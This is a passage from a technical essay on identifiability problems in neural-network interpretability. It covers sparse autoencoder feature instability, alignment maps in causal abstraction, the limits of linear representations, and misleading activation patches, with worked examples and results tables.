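The proof compares flat patches of activation space. Inputs that activate the same 40 directions in the first SAE lie close to a 40-dimensional patch. If their codes are diverse and both SAEs have small errors, the second SAE must have nearly the same patch. When two patches in the first SAE share only one direction, the matching patches in the second must also share exactly one, and it must point almost the same way. Repeating this for every direction matches the whole dictionary.

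After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, with help from an OpenAI model. They found that their diversity assumption was too weak. It required one varied batch of inputs that all have the same active directions in the first SAE, but the proof also needs those inputs to have the same active directions as one another in the second SAE. They replaced the assumption and repaired the proof.

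With 40 active directions and a perfect restricted isometry, the theorem limits the error to about ζ/152, where ζ measures how diverse the codes are. The activations in these experiments have length one, so ζ cannot be much more than one and the error must stay below about 0.007. On Pythia the mean squared errors are between 0.148 and 0.179, so a typical error is about 0.4, roughly sixty times the limit. The theorem therefore does not cover these SAEs, though they might still agree, because its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

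To find out, Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type from different random starts. They began with the TopK design and allowed negative coefficients, then added a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The last change addresses a known weakness: a single set of weighted sums is often a poor way to find the best code. In the table, code agreement is the proportion of directions active in either run that are active in both.

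| SAE | Synthetic data: squared error | Synthetic data: code agreement | Pythia-160M: squared error | Pythia-160M: code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic activations, which came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions, the multistep encoder made separate runs agree almost perfectly, even though its typical error of about 0.03 exceeds the theorem's limit. On Pythia, the same encoder gave the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Two runs shared roughly 22 of their 40 active directions, compared with 31 when the only change was to allow negative coefficients. The multistep encoder also reduced agreement on an image model.

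Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations. Another explanation is that no single best solution exists. The synthetic data were sparse by construction, but Pythia's activations may not come from a sparse dictionary. If many sparse dictionaries approximate them about equally well, a more flexible encoder can reduce the error without making the runs agree. These experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations.

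### Changing the seed, the data and the dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured agreement for much larger dictionaries. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 directions each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each direction in one SAE with a direction in the other to maximise the average cosine between pairs. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction led to the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7 for both.

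By this standard, 42% of the features were shared. When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is fairly generous because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, although random directions in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

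The unmatched features are not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automated test. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the country-name feature and could not have known from that SAE that it was missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) reported that unstable features tend to lie in small subspaces that do recur.

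Runs may disagree because the SAEs saw too little data or because training stopped at different imperfect solutions, and neither is an identification problem. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the second cause, since the training objective has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves). Longer training increased the overlap between runs, which fits either explanation. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more directions could be active at once, and it was higher for SAEs with a penalty than for those with the TopK rule.

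*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. Both must have the same objective, the sample must become representative as it grows, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its features. More data makes the sample more representative, but it cannot make the best solution unique.

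They then trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and two other language models, and compared the SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The table gives the percentage of Gemma features that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

| Training activations | SAE with a TopK-type rule | SAE with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
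| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The percentages keep rising as the budget grows, which would not happen if the problem were purely one of identification. Sampling error is therefore a large part of the disagreement at small budgets. Reconstruction approached the reference much sooner, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction would stop collecting data while most of the features were still changing.

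These results do not show that the features would eventually agree completely. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries. A feature's position in an SAE is arbitrary, so the runs probably began from the same starting weights, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were trained on sixteen times as much data as the largest budget here, and SAEs trained from two different seeds still shared fewer than half of their features. The comparison is rough because the models and SAEs differ, but it suggests that more data alone would not remove the disagreement. Choosing the run with the lowest error may not help much either, because the most accurate SAE in the Pythia experiments was also the least consistent.

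Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. They added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had been missing. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in different directions. Some of these redundant directions resembled several directions in the smaller SAE at once, as a direction for "blue square" would resemble one for "blue" and one for "square".

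Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It broke a direction for Einstein into parts that they interpreted as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that a researcher can describe the same direction as one unit or as several. It does not establish that the network builds Einstein from those parts, because the second SAE also assumes sparsity. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, since no size they tried gave a complete list of indivisible features.

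### Is sparsity a property of the network?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that sparsity is a reasonable assumption, because most topics are absent from most texts. They can also point out that the features SAEs find usually make sense to people, but this is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on versions of the Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from the trained models, and reconstruction was similar too. A plausible reason is that text itself is sparse, since each word is absent from most sentences, and that random weights preserve some of this structure.

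Peng and colleagues make a better case by deriving predictions that could fail. They assume that a true sparse dictionary exists and that the SAE has too few directions to recover all of it. They prove that the SAE still recovers the most frequent features if it allows the right number of active directions. The proof covers a feature only if its frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features the SAE has no room for. Common features should therefore reappear in larger SAEs and in SAEs trained on different data.

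They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on 90 million texts. At the same cosine threshold of 0.7, 73% of the features in the 4,096-direction SAEs for one model, and 69% for the other, had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For comparison, the directions found by principal component analysis, which are perpendicular and chosen for greatest variance, usually had almost no overlap and never more than 15%.

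These figures are compatible with the low agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the least overlap in large dictionaries, which contain many rare features, and the theory guarantees stability only for common ones. The results also suggest that excessive sparsity causes some of the splitting that Leask and colleagues observed. As the dictionary grew, a feature for text beginning with "a" became harder to find and then returned. This did not happen when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active directions as the larger ones.

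Hierarchical features remain ambiguous even in this theory. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an analyst can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "labrador" direction and increase the "dog" coefficient to compensate, and each feature will still be active for exactly the same inputs. The data can therefore identify when a feature is active without identifying its direction. A researcher who wants to alter the network by adding that direction needs to know both.

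Stability across sizes and datasets is good evidence that these SAEs respond to a common structure. But every SAE in the comparison assumes sparsity, and the structure could come from the texts rather than from anything the models learned. Repeating the tests on embedding models with random weights would help separate these possibilities. Peng and colleagues also compared features with known categories, such as the places and species a text mentions, which provides some evidence from outside the SAE. The largest SAEs matched these categories best, but that shows only that the categories can be read from the activations, which a probe would also show.

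Experiments with small artificial networks provide a different kind of support. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that such networks can learn to store more features than they have neurons, provided that the features are sparse. However, they chose the features themselves, so the results don't show that a language model has learned to do the same.

The most direct evidence comes from neurons, which researchers can examine without training an SAE. Arora and colleagues found that some neurons describe a language model's circuits as sparsely as SAEs do, which suggests that sparsity is a real property of at least part of the network's computation. The finding also weakens the case for using sparsity to choose the axes, because the neurons and the SAE's dictionary are different sets of directions and both give sparse descriptions.

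## Linearity as an identifying restriction

A researcher can train an SAE without first guessing what the network computes. Another approach starts with a guess, in the form of a simple algorithm, and looks for that algorithm inside the network. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on both have matching effects. If the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two objects are the same, changing some part of the activations must change the network's output exactly as changing that variable changes the algorithm's.

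To make the comparison, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function φ that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher then assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. Causal abstraction requires φ to be invertible, so that the researcher can translate altered coordinates back into activations, but does not require it to be linear. Researchers add the linearity restriction themselves, usually by allowing only rotations.

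### Swapping one variable

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both match or if neither does. One algorithm first computes L (whether w = x) and R (whether y = z), then answers "true" if L and R agree.

For the input (A, A, B, B), which researchers call the base, L and R are both true, so the answer is "true". For another input, the source (C, D, E, E), L is false. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the base but give L its value from the source, and the answer becomes "false".

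Suppose that a network codes L and R as l and r, with 1 for true and −1 for false, but spreads them over two neurons:

h = ((l + r)/√2, (r − l)/√2).

The network's later layers output "true" if the first neuron is further from zero than the second. The base produces (1.41, 0) and the source produces (0, 1.41). Copying either neuron from the source into the base gives a tie, so neither neuron plays the role of L. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers l and r, which are (1, 1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. Copying the first rotated coordinate from the source into the base gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (0, 1.41). The network now outputs "false", as the algorithm does.

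*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to find such rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, performs many swaps, and trains the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

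Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a small three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality perfectly. They tried three algorithms that also solve the task. The table gives the best accuracy from three runs. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Algorithm's intermediate step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Compute the left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
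| Copy the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The obvious interpretation is that the first layer computes both equalities. No alignment with whole neurons scored above 73% for that algorithm, so the result depends on the rotation.

Perfect accuracy does not prove that a network represents a variable. Another experiment used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. One rotation gave 100% accuracy for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a further rotation split the same coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network had apparently stored the two words and not the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, which is evidence that this network does represent the equality relation.

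### The theorem for unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. Without the linear restriction, these scores therefore could not distinguish between algorithms for the task.

The proof builds the algorithm into the map φ. One example is the algorithm that copies the first object, which failed in every layer above. φ can give each input its own number and repeat that number in every coordinate, so that the base (A, A, B, B) becomes (0.1, 0.1) and the source (C, D, E, E) becomes (0.2, 0.2). If we assign the first coordinate to the copied object and leave the second unassigned, the swap produces (0.2, 0.1).

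No input produces that pair of numbers, so we can choose the activation that φ translates it back into. We can also work out from the pair which two inputs were involved. The algorithm would take C from the source and the rest from the base, compare C with A and B with B, and answer "false". We therefore make φ translate (0.2, 0.1) back into an unused activation from which the network outputs "false", and do the same for every other combination. All the swaps then have the right effect, but only because we have written the algorithm's answers into φ.

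This construction requires different inputs to produce different activations at every layer (input-injectivity), because otherwise φ could not distinguish the inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. This holds when the weights are randomly initialized and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared an activation. The proof assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, so rounding could create exceptions.

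Output-surjectivity means that at every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer. This can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may not be the top prediction for any activation. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such failures are rare. The activation need not be one that any real text produces, so the theorem allows swaps that put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

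The other assumptions are easier to judge. The inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. The network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron more than they require in each layer. The network must also give the correct answer to every input, so the theorem does not cover networks that make errors.

Computers also store numbers with limited precision, whereas the proof relies on a continuum of values. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, too few for a single coordinate to label all 125 trillion three-token prompts that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows. This limit matters little in practice, since an experiment uses far fewer prompts.

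### Alignments with untrained networks

A perfect map may exist but be hard to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. For φ they used reversible networks, which are non-linear but invertible, and made them more powerful by adding layers. On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that computes both equalities now aligned almost perfectly with all three layers. The earlier conclusion that the equalities are in the first layer depended on the linear restriction. The algorithm that copies the first object still scored about 50%. The activations did contain the first object, so the reversible network was probably not powerful enough.

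They also studied indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes learned the task. But with a powerful map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random.

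An untrained model cannot compute the answer, "Juana", but its activations still contain the whole prompt. A powerful alignment map φ can compute the answer from those activations and use the swap to move the model to an activation that produces "Juana". The map then solves the task, while the model only stores the prompt and outputs the answer.

For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

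This partly solves the problem, because researchers can apply the same kind of map to a trained and an untrained network, using the untrained one like a placebo test. The eight-layer map succeeds on both, so its success isn't evidence of what the model learned. The linear map is equally flexible in both cases, so its higher accuracy on the trained model must come from something that training changed.

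An untrained network is a poor baseline when its hidden layer is far larger than its input. Geiger and colleagues found that even rotations scored above chance on such networks. Training can also change the score for irrelevant reasons. The two smallest Pythia models aligned less well after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become bunched in a few directions. In some experiments, the linear map scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so the map may have learned part of the task.

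A better score after training also does not mean the algorithm is unique. Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with one network, and training could make more than one of them easier to align. Researchers also cannot use the comparison to decide how complex a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read their results as support for linear representations, but admitted they could not justify this formally.

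### Predicting new cases

Another way to expose a bad map is to test it on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model tracks the order of names should have worked for any names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply to the theorem on this point. They accept the theorem, and accept that even a strange map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and an alignment that relies on how the network itself encodes information is more likely to predict this.

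They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the variables behind a model's behaviour and then predicted whether the model would handle altered versions of the task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Testing predictions on new cases is a good way to rule out the most contrived maps, since a table of answers is no use for a case it does not contain. But researchers must then decide which new cases should count, instead of which maps to allow, and a map can generalise to some cases and not to others.

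### The same problem with probes

Interpretability researchers had already encountered this problem with probes. If activations retain the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe can compute anything from them that could be computed from the prompt. The probe's accuracy may then reflect what it has learned rather than what the network has made easy to read.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A network cannot have learned labels that the researchers invented afterwards, so success at the control task measures how much the probe can memorise. They favoured probes that predicted the real property well and the random labels badly. Others proposed reporting a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, or measuring how concisely the labels can be described using the probe. According to Sutter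 and colleagues, the field never settled on a principled way to choose a probe.

### Do networks represent things linearly?

Restricting maps and probes to linear functions would be reasonable if networks encoded information linearly. The linear representation hypothesis holds that they do, with each concept occupying a direction or a flat subspace of the activations. Its supporters cite many successes, including linear representations of sentiment, grammar and the truth of statements. They also argue that later layers can easily use linearly encoded information because each layer starts by taking weighted sums. But networks could also use other encodings, since later layers include non-linear operations too.

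A mathematical result offers firmer support at the final layer. A language model assigns each possible next token k a score uₖ·h, where h is the final activation and uₖ is a learned vector, and converts the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens,

log(pₖ/p₀) = (uₖ − u₀)·h.

Suppose that another model with activations h′ of the same size gives the same probabilities for every text. Choose as many tokens as h has dimensions, and stack the vectors uₖ − u₀ into a matrix U, with U′ for the other model. Then Uh = U′h′, and if both matrices are invertible,

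h = U⁻¹U′h′.

The next-token probabilities therefore determine the final activations up to an invertible linear map. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved a general version of this result in 2021. The condition on the matrices is plausible because vocabularies contain many more tokens than activations have dimensions.

This is a restriction because, without some such structure, the activations could be transformed by any invertible function. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that hidden variables cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. But the result still allows every remixing x = (DM)(M⁻¹z), so the axes remain ambiguous. It does not imply that any concept lies along a direction, and it does not directly cover earlier layers. It also assumes that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which real models never do.

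Circular features are the best-known evidence against the hypothesis. Language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, so no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. However, the circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate that plane and replace both coordinates at once. Circles therefore refute the claim that every concept is a single direction, but not the claim that concepts occupy flat subspaces.

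Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, provide a clearer counterexample. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences and found that the direction of an activation encoded the symbol while its size encoded the position. Suppose that symbols A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the second position has a tenth the weight of the first. The sequence AB is then encoded as (1, 0.1). Changing its first symbol to B adds (−1, 1), and changing its second to A adds (0.1, −0.1). Both changes lie along the same line, so no linear map can separate the two positions. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard said that nobody had yet found a non-linear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

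Whether an encoding is linear can depend on how the researcher describes the variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. If we code colour, ownership and turn each as 1 or −1, a piece's colour is the product of its ownership and the turn, and a weighted sum of those two cannot reproduce their product.

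The shape of a representation may also suggest a computation that the model does not use. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but does not count around it. Asked for the month six months after August, it uses a general mechanism for base-10 addition to add 6 and 8, then converts the result, 14, to February.

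### Linear maps can also find false variables

The theorem for arbitrary maps does not apply when φ is restricted to linear functions, but a linear map can still align a network with an algorithm that the network does not use. Suppose that a language model's activations have two coordinates. The first is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman. The second makes the next verb singular when the coordinate is negative and plural when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so the model correctly uses a singular verb after both.

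Now consider the absurd algorithm in which women take plural verbs. Write each activation as

h = z₁(1, 1) + z₂(0, 1).

This map is linear and invertible, and z₁ equals the gender coordinate. The man has z = (−1, 0) and the woman has z = (1, −2). Putting the woman's z₁ into the man's activation gives z = (1, 0), or h = (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives h = (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both results match the absurd algorithm, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

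Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of activations are far enough apart. They also prove this for rotations, under stricter conditions. In the example above, a rotation can move the man's activation only as far as the boundary between singular and plural. If the gender coordinates were −2 and 2, a rotation of 45 degrees would make the verb plural.

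A rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates was enough to find the gender-to-verb alignment in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Comparing the model with an untrained one would probably not expose this alignment, since the model learns both directions during training.

A more worrying case involved a seriously proposed algorithm. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to align this variable using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Yet removing the two coordinates found by the map lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore hardly seems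 to need the coordinates the map found, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Argued for, tested or convenient?

By the economists' standard, linearity has better support than many of the exclusions that Sims attacked. Researchers have reasons to expect it, and it has helped them predict behaviour on new inputs. But Geiger and colleagues adopted it in distributed alignment search largely for convenience. They defined the intervention for any invertible function and then assumed rotations, noting that non-linear maps would be harder to implement efficiently. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, kept the rotation when they extended the method to Alpaca, a larger language model.

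Linearity is difficult to test because each alignment also tests a hypothesized algorithm. If a linear map fails, the algorithm may be wrong or the network may encode its variables non-linearly. Similarly, a failed overidentification test in econometrics does not show which exclusion restriction is false. Rotations cannot find the carry variable in Llama, for example, and the more flexible map appears to have found a spurious alignment. Llama may have no carry variable, or it may have one that only a non-linear map could isolate. A sufficiently powerful map would find an alignment in either case.

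## What experiments on a network identify

Economists have to infer causal effects because they never see the same person both treated and untreated. Interpretability researchers can run a network on a prompt, run it again with one activation changed, and compare the outputs, so they observe both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). If they keep the random seed fixed, the difference is the exact effect of that change on that prompt.

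The researcher sets the activation directly, so there is no selection into treatment and no non-compliance. Deaton's complaint that experiments do not identify the median effect does not apply either, because the researcher has every prompt's score with and without the change and can see which scores rose and which fell.

Rerunning a network with part of it changed shows only what that change does. It doesn't show which variables the network uses, whether other parts could also produce the behaviour, or whether a real input would ever put the network in the altered state.

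### Patching and ablation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain activation patching with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. It is also possible to patch only the part of an activation that lies along some direction v of length one. If h is the original activation and h′ the saved one, the result is

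h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. These two methods can give different answers. If a neuron's value is always between 9 and 11, setting it to zero may wreck the output, while setting it to its average of 10 may change nothing.

An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a part is unused. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, and both equal 1 when the text is in French. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Large models have backups of this kind, including components that become active only when an earlier one is missing. The amount of redundancy a researcher finds depends on how they divide up the activations. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word SAE features, which significantly lowered the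 model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. With one family of SAEs, however, the word nearly always recovered its rank.

### A patch that misleads

Suppose that a layer's activation is (h₁, h₂). The first number is 1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the second is always 0. The later layers use only h₂, so on real inputs they get no information about the concept from this layer. Now patch from an input with the concept into one without it, along v = (1, 1)/√2:

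(−1, 0) + (0.71 + 0.71) × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The patch changes h₂ from 0 to 1, which changes the output, even though nothing in the network uses h₁. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that v encodes the concept.

The direction v combines a direction that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the first disconnected and the second dormant. Patching along (1, 0) alone changes only h₁, which the later layers ignore, and patching along (0, 1) alone changes nothing because both inputs have h₂ = 0. Distributed alignment search selects directions by their effect on the output, so it can easily find combinations like v.

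This resembles a broken exclusion restriction. The researcher assumes that the patch affects the output only through the network's own encoding of the concept, but it works through h₂, just as a lottery win might improve health by cheering people up. Unlike an economist, who can't hold the winners' mood fixed, the researcher can test for this by holding h₂ at 0 and repeating the patch, which then leaves the output unchanged.

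### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small using the indirect object task, in which the model must finish a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use the signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP, a block of neurons between these two groups of components, seemed to contribute little.

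Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order, once in the MLP and once in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. They split the direction they found there into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and the remainder. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they called a direction disconnected if it does not affect the three main name-copying components.

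In the table, "preference" is the fall in the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A fall of more than 100% means the average log-odds favor the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP: preference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
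| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and patching along the MLP direction cuts this to about 6 to 1. Removing the part of the direction that should be irrelevant eliminates most of that effect, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect after the same removal. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which amounts to a failed placebo test.

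Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test also rejects sound directions. They used a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The third value carries the input. If x is 1, patching in the third value from an input of 5 gives an output of 5. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives only 1.8.

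That calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such directions to length one in their experiments. With rescaling, the output is 5, so the sound direction passes. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, with or without its disconnected part, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

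Wu and colleagues also argued that flipping only 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since they had seen accuracies of around 85% in the larger model Alpaca. The preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three components, each with this much influence, would together reverse the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got almost the same results: intervening in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP flipped 4%. They had a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the other fact's answer. The experiment with names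 avoided this problem by using new names, objects and sentence templates for the evaluation.

What remains in dispute is whether the word "illusion" is fair. In the two-number example,

h₂ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 − (h₁ − h₂)/2.

One could say that the later layers ignore the concept, or that they receive it along two directions whose effects cancel. These descriptions agree for every possible activation, so they are observationally equivalent and no rerun can separate them. Makelov and colleagues thought the second description implausible. They expect misleading directions in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components, so it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained cancelling signals. They also assume that components such as MLPs are natural units of explanation. Wu and colleagues see the directions as plain facts about how networks distribute information. Méloux and colleagues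 think that stating the goal of an explanation resolves the dispute, since a direction can be useful for prediction and control without describing the normal mechanism. The MLP direction is a poor example of such a direction because it hardly controls the answer by itself.

### States that never arise naturally

No real input produces the patched activation (0, 1) in the two-number example. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is a common problem. Suppose the activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes, some patches of this kind will produce activations outside the natural region. The paper also reports measurements of unnatural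 activations produced by three popular methods, including SAE reconstruction and a version of distributed alignment search.

An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from natural ones doesn't affect anything the researcher is making claims about. But it can activate a pathway that real inputs never use. In one of the paper's examples, activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The four natural activations give 0, 0, −1 and −2, so none of them activates the unit.

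To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the silent unit becomes active at 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The score is also 0.5, the same as for one of the natural A activations, so the patch appears to have worked. In an extended version, the same patch brings the network closer to choosing a third class, C. A signal from elsewhere in the network normally has to exceed 1 to produce C, but after the patch 0.75 is enough, and a researcher would notice this change only by happening to test the right context.

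Grant and colleagues propose training the alignment to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. On synthetic data, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. Alignments with less divergence also transferred better to unfamiliar classes. They acknowledge that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

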